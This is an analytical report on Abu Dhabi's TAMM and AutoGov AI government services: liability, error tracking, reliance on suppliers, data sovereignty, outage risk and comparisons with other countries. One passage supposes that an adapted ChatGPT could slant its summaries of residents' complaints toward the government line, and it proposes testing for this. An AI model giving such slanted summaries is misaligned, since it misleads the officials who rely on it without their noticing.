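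The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) didn't say in its launch statement for AutoGov who would be liable for the system's mistakes. The closest published text is the *Terms of Use* for DGE's website, which says visitors use the site and its applications "at your own risk". The terms exclude liability for errors and delays, even in cases of negligence. Where the law doesn't allow that, they limit damages to what the user paid for access, and access is free. They also require users to cover DGE's legal costs for claims that arise from their use of the site. Abu Dhabi's economic development department, ADDED, similarly offers its site "as is".

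Disclaimers like these are common and mostly harmless on a website where people read press releases, but they would be unreasonable for software that spends people's money. TAMM and AutoGov may have terms more favorable to users, and a court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer against someone who suffered a serious loss. Until DGE states its position clearly, users can't rule out having to pay for a mistake, or at least having to argue about who should.

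Banks have already solved much of this problem. Under Britain's Direct Debit Guarantee, the bank refunds a customer immediately if an automatic payment goes wrong, then works out who was at fault. DGE could offer the same for AutoGov payments, cancel any fine that results from a renewal it missed, and buy insurance against rare large losses like the crash. If 16,000 errors a year cost an average of 500 dirhams each, refunds would total 8 million dirhams, about 1% of what DGE says TAMM saves the government every year.

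### Counting the errors

It is unclear whether DGE keeps or publishes figures on wrong payments, missed renewals or successful appeals. TAMM's service recovery index and the ratings of its assistant come closest, but neither measures how often the system is wrong.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that a test report on an AI agent include how often the agent follows the rules, how often it attempts something forbidden, how frequent and severe its errors are, and how well it recovers from them. It keeps these results separate instead of combining them into one score, and calls for setting minimum standards before testing begins. The advice is for banks, but nearly all of it would suit AutoGov, where a single satisfaction score of 94% could hide a small number of terrible mistakes.

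DGE would also need to look for errors that nobody reports. It could recheck a random sample of 2,000 completed transactions every month, including approvals, and publish the results by type of service. If one transaction in a thousand were wrong, a monthly sample would contain only about two errors, too few to measure the rate precisely, but a year of samples would give a decent estimate. The monthly samples would also quickly show if an update had raised the rate to one in fifty.

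A low number of appeals could mean that the system rarely makes mistakes, or that people don't know they can appeal. The share of appeals that succeed is more informative, particularly if DGE breaks it down by rule. If importers won 60% of their appeals under one rule and 5% under the others, officials would know to check the code for that rule first.

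## How far does it depend on outside suppliers?

Abu Dhabi relies on outside companies for nearly every part of the programme, and most of the technology is American. The government calls its cloud "sovereign", which is largely fair with regard to where the data is stored. The term is less convincing with regard to which countries' laws apply to the companies that hold the data and who could switch the service off.

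### Who supplies what

Microsoft has the largest role. Besides Copilot, it provides TAMM with Azure for cloud computing, Dynamics 365 for customer records and Power BI for reports, according to the Department of Government Enablement (DGE). The centre that watches for cyberattacks on the government also runs on Microsoft products.

| Supplier | What it provides | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|
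| Microsoft | Azure, office software, Copilot, security monitoring | American shareholders and others, through the stock market |
| Core42 | The sovereign cloud, built on Azure | G42, in Abu Dhabi |
| Inception | AI for procurement and hiring | G42 |
| OpenAI | Models for checking applications against rules | A private American company |
| e& | The government data centre | The UAE's federal investment fund, as majority owner |

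There are smaller suppliers too. NVIDIA, the American chip designer, lists itself, Oracle and the consultancy Deloitte among the companies working on DGE's systems.

The government has less choice than the list suggests, because several of these products depend on Microsoft. Core42's cloud runs on Azure. OpenAI's business customers in the UAE also store their data in Azure data centres, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers*. A serious fault at Microsoft could therefore disrupt services that the government buys from three companies.

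DGE signed a sovereign cloud agreement with Microsoft and Core42 in March 2025. Under the multi-year deal, Core42 adds its control software, Insight, to Azure (Department of Government Enablement, 2025). Such software usually restricts where a customer's programs can run and who can open its files. Microsoft provides the underlying infrastructure, so Abu Dhabi gets new Azure features without building its own cloud, which would cost far more and probably work less well.

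### Where the data sits

Storing data in a country is easier than processing it there. A chatbot can store its conversations on a server in Abu Dhabi but send each question to a model in Texas, so the text still leaves the country.

OpenAI closed this gap in two steps. It began offering storage in the UAE in November 2025. In August 2026, it began running its models on customers' content inside the country for the business and education versions of ChatGPT (Middle East AI News, *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*). The food import pilot also uses OpenAI's local service, on chips in UAE data centres, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*. DGE says Copilot's AI processing also stays within the UAE.

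It is harder to find out who owns the data and whether suppliers may train models on it. Core42 says DGE wanted citizens' data and the government's intellectual property to stay protected under UAE jurisdiction, which doesn't answer either question. DGE does not appear to have published the contracts. Microsoft and OpenAI say in their standard business terms that they don't train their general models on customers' data by default, but a government contract can be stricter or looser.

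Officials' corrections may be the most valuable data. Each time a food inspector overrules the AI, the supplier could learn how to improve its product, which it could then sell to other governments. Abu Dhabi might be happy to allow this in return for a discount, but it should make that choice deliberately. DGE could settle the matter by stating publicly, in two sentences, who owns this data and whether suppliers may train AI on it.

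### Whose law reaches the supplier

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over and fought the case to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires an American provider to produce data within its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is held.

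American officials generally still need a warrant or another court order to get Abu Dhabi's files, and the company can challenge it. But the company can't refuse an order just because the data is kept in the UAE. When French senators asked Microsoft France's legal director in 2025 whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, he said he could not.

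Encryption helps if the government alone holds the keys, because Microsoft could then hand over only scrambled text. But AI normally has to work on readable text, so the system must unscramble an application before a model can check it. Specialised chips can keep the data hidden from the cloud operator even then. DGE does not appear to have said who holds its keys or whether it uses such chips.

Core42 may also offer some legal protection. If an Emirati company runs the cloud and Microsoft's staff cannot open the files, Microsoft can argue that it doesn't control those files. That argument depends on Core42 remaining Emirati, but American chip rules now give the company a strong reason to change its nationality.

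### Permission to buy chips

The United States requires licences to export advanced AI chips to the UAE, mainly because it fears they could end up serving Chinese companies. On 10 July 2026 it stopped requiring licences for chips used there by UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and American companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, Reuters reported (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

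The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) excludes state-owned companies and government contractors from its exemption for government agencies, so the exemption probably doesn't cover e&. The rule also doesn't specify whether the departments of a single emirate, such as DGE, count as agencies "of the UAE". This could matter because, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), approval has to cover every end user as well as the final recipient of the chips.

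The exemption expires for G42 and Core42 on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply to the US government for a new approval. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 declined to comment.

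A sale would secure the chips, but it could also put the operator of Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud directly under the CLOUD Act. The government might avoid this by moving Core42's public-sector work into a separate Emirati company before any sale. That company would have to get its own approval for chips or rent computing from a company that already has approval.

G42 has made large concessions before. It removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and it has since agreed to a monitoring system for American chips in the UAE. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026), written by the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, says the system gives American partners "continuous, verifiable visibility" over the chips. The system is meant to catch forbidden users, which should be possible by recording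 who used each chip and for how long, without reading any data. It is unclear what the system records, or whether it covers chips used for government work.

Losing the exemption would probably not stop TAMM, because chips already in the country would keep working and the government doesn't need very many. Its data centre and backup site have a combined capacity of 19 megawatts, according to the Department of Government Enablement (DGE). G42's planned campus for AI companies is to reach 5,000 megawatts. The government could presumably get chips first, since a few thousand would make a big difference to DGE and G42 would hardly miss them.

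### Who can switch it off

A supplier can also withdraw software that the government already uses. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Earlier that year the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself.

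Abu Dhabi is in a much stronger position than the court. The UAE is a close American ally, and its suppliers need its money. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI was seeking more money from the Gulf when it signed its agreements with Abu Dhabi in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). A company is unlikely to cut off a customer that is also an investor unless its government orders it to.

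American policy could change, though. Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the State Department linked the UAE's access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance". Some Democrats oppose the current arrangement. In a statement quoted by Freifeld, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump. An American official has denied that the purchase won the UAE access to chips, and The Next Web notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. Still, a later administration could reverse the arrangement fairly quickly, while Abu Dhabi would need years to replace Azure.

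The models would be easier to replace. The previous version of TAMM used a G42 platform called Compass 2.0, which offers many open-source models alongside OpenAI's, according to Welsch. Once the government has downloaded an open-source model to its own machines, no supplier can remotely withdraw it. DGE could run TAMM's assistant on one of these models for a day each year to find out how much worse the service becomes and which features stop working.

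### G42 and the state

G42's investors include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state investment funds. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother, chairs the company. He is also the country's national security adviser and leads Abu Dhabi's largest sovereign wealth fund. As Deputy Ruler, he chairs the council that reviews the digital strategy, and he was present when DGE made its cloud agreement with Microsoft and Core42.

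Most governments keep officials away from contracts with companies they run, so that the buyer can bargain hard and drop a supplier that performs badly. A DGE manager unhappy with Core42 or Inception would have to complain about a company whose chairman reviews the manager's programme. The problem may grow, because the Department of Government Enablement (2026) says Inception's software could spread from procurement and hiring into other back-office work.

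The arrangement has some advantages. A company so close to the government is unlikely to abandon it in a crisis, and one person with authority over several organisations can settle disputes between them. Many countries also buy electricity or weapons from state-owned companies.

Personal data is more sensitive than electricity. In 2016 Apple fought the FBI in court rather than help it unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Core42 seems very unlikely to resist the UAE's security services in the same way, because the chairman of its parent company, G42, is the country's national security adviser. No public evidence shows that G42 has passed TAMM data to the security services. But residents can't count on Core42 as a check on the state. Microsoft may be the only company involved that is independent enough to refuse a request and would risk its reputation by complying.

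### A version of ChatGPT for the government

In February 2026 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI and G42 were adapting ChatGPT for the UAE. The article, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), said the chatbot would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might come with limits on content. OpenAI officials confirmed that the country's government would use it. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

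OpenAI planned to keep offering its global version in the UAE, adjusted where local law prohibits certain content. Developers adapt an existing model by giving it extra training, which can teach it a dialect and also change how it talks about politics.

The same day, OpenAI published rules for local versions of ChatGPT. Under them, these versions may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". If the law requires the model to leave something out, it must disclose to the user what kind of information is missing and why. Taken literally, the rules would forbid a chatbot that presented the monarchy's opinions as neutral fact. A chatbot that gave accurate answers but always led with the government's achievements would be harder to catch.

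Neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have announced a release since then. In November 2026, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, agreed to supply OpenAI's models to the UAE's public sector, companies and schools for five years, according to Stanciuc. It is unclear whether officials will get the adapted model or the standard ones.

A political slant could matter if an official asked for a summary of residents' complaints about a new policy and got one that played down the criticism. The official might not notice, and the government would be misled by its own system. A slant would make no difference to someone asking when a driving licence expires. Researchers could test for one by putting the same few hundred questions to the adapted and standard versions, in Arabic and English, and comparing the answers.

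### What the war did to data centres

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, attributed the attacks to Iran. The authorities cut the power after a fire at one of the UAE sites, and at least 60 of Amazon's cloud services had problems, according to Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted*. The disruption affected banking, payment and food delivery apps, among others.

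Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported Amazon's warning that recovery would be "prolonged". The disruption still seems to have been milder than that caused by some software failures, which can take down websites around the world. Fortune (2026) described it as localised and limited, and quoted Mike Chapple, an IT professor, who said Amazon designs its services so that losing one data centre has relatively little effect. But the drones hit two in the same country, which that design may not be able to handle.

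There appears to be no public report of the strikes interrupting TAMM, which runs mainly on Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft's buildings are not obviously safer than Amazon's, and Iran has also threatened the data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions, which a well-prepared shop can do in an afternoon. A government that has promised to keep its data in the country can't follow that advice, so its data stays within range of the next attack.

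Other countries have protected government data by storing it abroad. Estonia keeps copies of important databases in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" with legal protections similar to an ordinary embassy's. Ukraine changed its law days before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 so that it could move government data to foreign clouds. DGE does not appear to have announced a foreign backup for TAMM. Storing an encrypted copy in a friendly country, with the keys kept in Abu Dhabi, would give up very little sovereignty and could preserve the land registry if the original were lost.

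### If TAMM went down

TAMM handles 18 million transactions a year, or about 49,000 a day. When Abu Dhabi had 80 separate websites and apps, a failure at one left the others working. Now a single fault could stop people from renewing visas, paying fines and registering births at the same time. Staff at service centres might not be able to help either, since they presumably rely on the same connections between agencies. A failure of UAE Pass, the federal login, would lock people out even if TAMM was working.

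If AutoGov were down for a week, some users' documents would expire without their knowing. DGE could easily deal with this by promising now to automatically extend any deadline that falls during an outage and charge no fines.

DGE's main protection against a local disaster is its backup site in Al Ain, more than 100 kilometres from the main data centre in Khalifa City. A single fire, flood or drone strike is very unlikely to affect both. The distance offers less protection in a war, since Iranian missiles can reach either city. It offers none against a software fault that spreads to both sites. In October 2025, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft disrupted Azure and Microsoft 365 around the world for hours.

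DGE has a central security team that monitors about 60,000 users to protect against hackers. This is probably much better than leaving each of more than 40 entities to defend itself, because attackers look for the weakest one, and a small agency would struggle to hire good security staff. DGE also gets warnings from Microsoft, which sees attacks on customers worldwide.

But the centre relies on two Microsoft products, Sentinel and Defender, to protect systems that also run on Microsoft's cloud. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. The State Department discovered the break-in before Microsoft did because it had paid for extra logs and its own staff were checking them. DGE could similarly send a copy of its security logs to a second company, preferably one owned by neither Microsoft nor G42.

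## Could other governments copy it?

Axios reported that Al Askar and DGE host "a parade of ministers" who dream of replicating TAMM, but argued that the UAE's all-powerful royal family allows changes a democracy couldn't make. This is mostly wrong about the app itself, because democracies have built nearly every part of it, some of them years earlier. The royal family's power better explains how fast Abu Dhabi put the parts together and how little say residents had.

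### Whether it takes a monarchy

Axios made the argument in a couple of sentences and gave no examples. The Next Web, citing Axios, went further and wrote that TAMM "only works because" an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state. The two articles therefore amount to one argument.

DGE's leaders say the hard part was getting agencies to agree. Rashid credits years of integration, backed by money and "the authority to require involvement". The two explanations overlap, since a ruler has that authority by default. But DGE's own powers come from a written law, and an elected legislature could pass a similar one.

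Passing a law may not be enough to move services online. In 2017 Germany gave its federal, state and local governments until the end of 2022 to put 575 kinds of service online, but they missed the deadline for most. The law set no penalties, and the states and towns kept their own systems. Denmark has been much stricter, and since 2014 has required residents aged 15 and over to receive official letters digitally unless they qualify for an exemption.

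Germany and Denmark are both democracies, so the difference probably has more to do with how they divide power. Germany's states have constitutional rights that Danish municipalities lack. Even DGE can't give orders to a UAE federal ministry or to Dubai.

### What the other parts need

A democracy can run a single login if the scheme has broad political support. Estonia makes identity cards compulsory and builds digital identity into them, while Swedes mostly log in with an identity that their banks issue. Britain passed a law for national identity cards in 2006, but a new government scrapped the scheme in 2010 and destroyed the register. Abu Dhabi's leaders don't face an election that could undo UAE Pass.

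Governments usually need a specific law to share people's records between public bodies. In the EU, they must also inform the people concerned, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2015 *Bara* case. Romania's tax authority had passed people's income data to the health insurance fund, which then billed them for contributions. A European version of AD Connect could still let residents submit a document only once, but the government would have to tell them who else would receive it.

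Automatic renewal is the easiest part to copy. Since 2014, British drivers have been able to pay vehicle tax by Direct Debit, which renews each year until they cancel it. The licensing agency checks that the car has a valid roadworthiness test, and stops taking payments once the driver reports a sale. The system has no AI agent and doesn't arrange the test or the insurance, but it does a good part of what Al Hassan promises for car registration.

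AI checks don't need much central power either, because one agency can start with its own rules, as Abu Dhabi's food safety authority did. The limits apply when a government wants software to make the decision without an official. German law has allowed fully automatic administrative decisions since 2017, but only where another law permits them and the rule leaves no room for judgement. Under that test, software could reject a health certificate that is too old, but a person would have to decide whether an importer's evidence was "adequate".

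### Austria and Estonia

Austria has gone further than AutoGov in one respect, because parents don't have to authorise anything. Since May 2015 it has paid family allowance, a monthly benefit for nearly all families with children, without an application. The registry office records a birth in a central register, which sends the details to the tax administration. Software checks whether the family qualifies. If the records are complete, the parents get a letter and payments start. If something is missing, such as a bank account number, the letter asks for it.

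Austria's parliament had to change the family benefits law to allow this. Uptake doesn't depend on app downloads, so a better measure of success is how many families still have to send something in. Cross-border families are harder to handle because Austria may not hold all their records. Abu Dhabi would often have the same difficulty, since most of its residents come from other countries.

Austrian authorities and European judges have also set limits. From 2019 Austria paid families less for children living in poorer EU countries. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this was unlawful discrimination, and Austria had to pay the families the difference. The case wasn't about automation, but as with Robodebt, better software wouldn't have helped because the rule itself was unlawful. In 2020 Austria's data protection authority ordered the public employment service not to use a system that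 scored jobseekers' chances of finding work, because it thought the legal basis was inadequate, and a long court fight followed.

Estonia asks parents to confirm their benefits before it pays them. Since 2019 its Social Insurance Board has used the population register to find new births, work out which benefits each family can get and send the parents an offer. They log in, check the details and accept. This takes slightly more effort than Austria's method, but parents can catch a mistake before the state pays. Because parents don't have to apply for the offer, coverage of registered births should be close to complete, although Estonia now has fewer than 10,000 births a year.

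Under a 2017 government regulation, Estonian authorities base proactive services on state databases and people's presumed wishes. Estonian law also forbids agencies from setting up separate databases to collect the same data, so they have to share it. Parliament has authorised particular bodies, including the tax authority, to issue decisions without an official's direct involvement.

Data sharing can face opposition even in Estonia. In 2025 the police suspended a network of number-plate cameras after the Chancellor of Justice and others questioned its legal basis. The chancellor is an independent official who checks whether laws respect people's rights. Abu Dhabi has no comparable official, so residents can't expect the same scrutiny of its road cameras.

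### Ukraine's Diia

Ukraine is a better test of whether the idea needs wealth or a small population, because it has neither. Koval, the deputy minister of digital transformation, writes in *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services* that the country's services app, Diia, has more than 24 million users. Koval says the app and web portal reach more than 70% of Ukrainians over 14.

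The AI part is newer and much smaller. The assistant, Diia.AI, began with one service, an income certificate that people request by typing a sentence, according to *Diia.AI* by Fedorov, then the minister in charge. It uses Google's Gemini model, but Fedorov said the cloud model cannot access data from state registries. In May 2026 the assistant moved into the mobile app and added residence certificates for adults and children. It also notifies drivers of traffic fines and sends them a link to pay themselves, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. The ministry described the whole assistant as an open test.

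By March 2026 more than 200,000 people had tried Diia.AI but had received only about 6,000 certificates, or about three for every hundred users, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. Koval later wrote that more than a million people had tested the assistant within a week, presumably after it reached the app. The acting minister, Oleksandr Borniakov, gave a figure of more than 350,000 people and about two million messages, according to Glavnoe's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national AI agent for public services*. Both could be right if Borniakov spoke a few days into that week. Neither figure shows how many people got a document, so Ukraine, like Abu Dhabi, counts conversations more readily than results.

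Much of this depends on legislation. Ukraine's parliament passed a law on electronic public services in 2021. It covers services that agencies provide in an "automatic mode", as the digital ministry's comparison of the law with a proposed amendment shows. The amendment deals with how agencies consider and decide individual cases. According to the ministry's explanatory note, it would also make terminology consistent across laws.

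This needs sorting out partly because Ukraine has had a general law on administrative procedure since December 2023. Khliborob (2024) examines how the law's principles apply when people deal with the state online. Lawmakers elsewhere could expect similar work, since older rules about hearings, reasons and appeals were written for cases handled by officials. Smaller steps can need permission too. In June 2026 Ukraine's cabinet passed a resolution to allow AI in the software that staff use at service centres, according to dev.ua's *Artificial intelligence will speed up the work of ASCs*.

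Ukraine isn't currently a normal democracy, because it has been under martial law since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and has postponed elections. Koval writes that the urgency of the war "has swept away the old bureaucracy", so the emergency may have removed some of the obstacles that royal authority removes in Abu Dhabi. The war may explain some of the speed, but the basic design came first. Diia dates from 2020, and parliament passed the services law before the invasion.

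### Was AutoGov a world first?

The Department of Government Enablement called AutoGov both "the world's first AutoGov function" and the first "transactional AI public servant". The first claim is trivially true, because AutoGov is the department's own name for it. The second is doubtful, because Ukraine's Diia.AI was earlier if issuing a certificate counts as a transaction. Frolova's *Ukraine Launches World's First AI Assistant for Government Services via Diia* dates its launch announcement to 1 September 2025, six weeks before AutoGov came out.

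| | Launched | What starts it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| British vehicle tax | 2014 | The yearly due date | Sets up a Direct Debit once |
| Austrian family allowance | 2015 | A birth | Nothing, if the records are complete |
| Estonian family benefits | 2019 | A birth | Confirms an offer |
| Diia.AI certificates | September 2025 | A message from the user | Asks in the chat |
| AutoGov | October 2025 | An approaching deadline | Authorises the task once |
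| Diia.AI traffic fines | May 2026 | A new fine | Pays through a link |

Ukraine's claim to be first also has problems. GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world's first government AI agent* notes that Estonia, Singapore and the UK already had government AI assistants, but says Ukraine's was the first to provide services directly in a chat. OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025) repeats the claim, but Ukraine's own contact point supplied the entry. TAMM's assistant already offered bill payment in October 2024, so Ukraine's may only be the first from a national government to provide services this way.

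A narrower and more plausible claim is that AutoGov may be the first government app that lets people authorise a range of recurring tasks in advance, including payments to different agencies. That would still be a useful achievement, but AutoGov combines familiar ideas, and being first wouldn't show that other governments are far behind.

### The federal plan for AI agents

The UAE's federal government is now attempting something larger than TAMM. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced in April 2026 that the government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. That makes the deadline spring 2028, although officials still said "within two years" in late November.

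It isn't clear what counts towards the 50% target. In May, the plan was for models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently", according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). By August, officials had adopted the principle "Human leads, AI enables", as reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November refers to models "supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Under the newer wording, an agent that decides on an application and one that drafts an email about it could both qualify.

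The government does not appear to have published a rule for counting, and the choice of rule could greatly change the result. Suppose a ministry with ten services receives a million applications a year, only 10,000 of them for its five least popular services. Moving those five to AI agents would cover half its services but only 1% of its applications.

Some of the strategy's other targets are clearer. The government wants to train 80,000 federal employees, halve the time operations take, and keep at least 90% of its AI agents on secure government infrastructure. It also wants to improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90%, which is hard to interpret. If an office gets 95% of cases right, its accuracy can't rise by 90%, but it could cut its errors by 90% and get 99.5% right.

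Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and the president's brother, oversees the plan. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the national committee that runs it, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026). Everyone in this chain belongs to the government whose progress they are judging. The Federal National Council, the country's partly elected assembly, can question ministers but can only advise on laws.

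Progress so far consists mostly of launches and preparation. In May the government released its first AI assistants, for procurement, tax, customer service and technical support (Emirates247, *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid*, 2026). In September it added an AI adviser for the Cabinet (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026). In November it launched FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents, with 17 companies as its first partners. Nine companies will also help with training.

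An earlier deadline could have provided better evidence. *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026), a blog post by Noqta, a company that sells AI services, says federal bodies had 90 days from a workshop in June to redesign one service around AI agents and launch it. That period ended in mid-September. About a third of the two years has now passed, and the government does not appear to have published a list of the services that met the deadline or the share of its operations that AI agents now handle.

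In March 2027, the government will start rolling out Mira, a personal assistant meant to understand requests in people's own languages and gather the documents they need. It will begin with services such as residency, identity documents and passports, and should cover all government services by the end of 2027, according to Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*. The Cabinet has ordered every federal entity to connect to it.

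Mira overlaps with TAMM, which already renews passports and Emirates ID cards. In a headline, Aletihad called Mira the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services. If officials mean that literally, TAMM may have to send these requests through Mira or stop offering them. If both apps keep the services, a resident could authorise both to renew the same ID card, and somebody would have to make sure only one app pays. The two governments have not publicly explained how they will divide the work.

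Abu Dhabi and the federal government seem to be moving in parallel. According to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026), the council held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform in September. The federal Cabinet got its adviser the same month. Microsoft and G42 companies work with both governments. Mira will test whether a second government can build something like TAMM, but the federal government has similar rulers and many of the same suppliers, so even if Mira succeeds, that wouldn't settle whether a democracy could do it.

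### What would travel

A government could copy automatic renewals and AI checks against clear rules without much trouble, as long as people opt in to the renewals and officials make the decisions. The rule that only the resident who reported a broken streetlight can close the report would be even easier to copy, since any city could adopt it without new technology.

Another government would usually need new laws to link records across departments, pay benefits without an application, let software decide cases or create a department with DGE's powers. A federal country might also have to negotiate with its states or even change its constitution. This can take years, but some of the delay is useful because a legislature that has to approve each new use of people's records can ask who will see them and how someone can appeal.

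Money mainly buys speed. At Abu Dhabi's rate of $860 per resident, a country of 60 million people would spend about $52 billion over three years. Copying TAMM should cost far less, because software doesn't cost twice as much to write for twice as many people. Ukraine, a much poorer country, built Diia with some help from foreign donors. A less wealthy government would probably have to start with a few services instead of replacing its cloud, accounting systems and app all at once.

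The number of organisations seems to matter more than population. Diia has more than five times as many users as TAMM. DGE had to bring together just over 40 government entities, most of them under one Executive Council, whereas Germany has more than 10,000 municipalities.

Compulsory data sharing is the hardest part to copy. England tried to collect patients' records from family doctors in a central database called care.data, but abandoned it in 2016 after more than a million people opted out. Abu Dhabi avoided that outcome by making Malaffi, its health-record exchange, mandatory. A democracy might not need to do the same. Austria lets patients opt out of its national health record, and only a few percent have.
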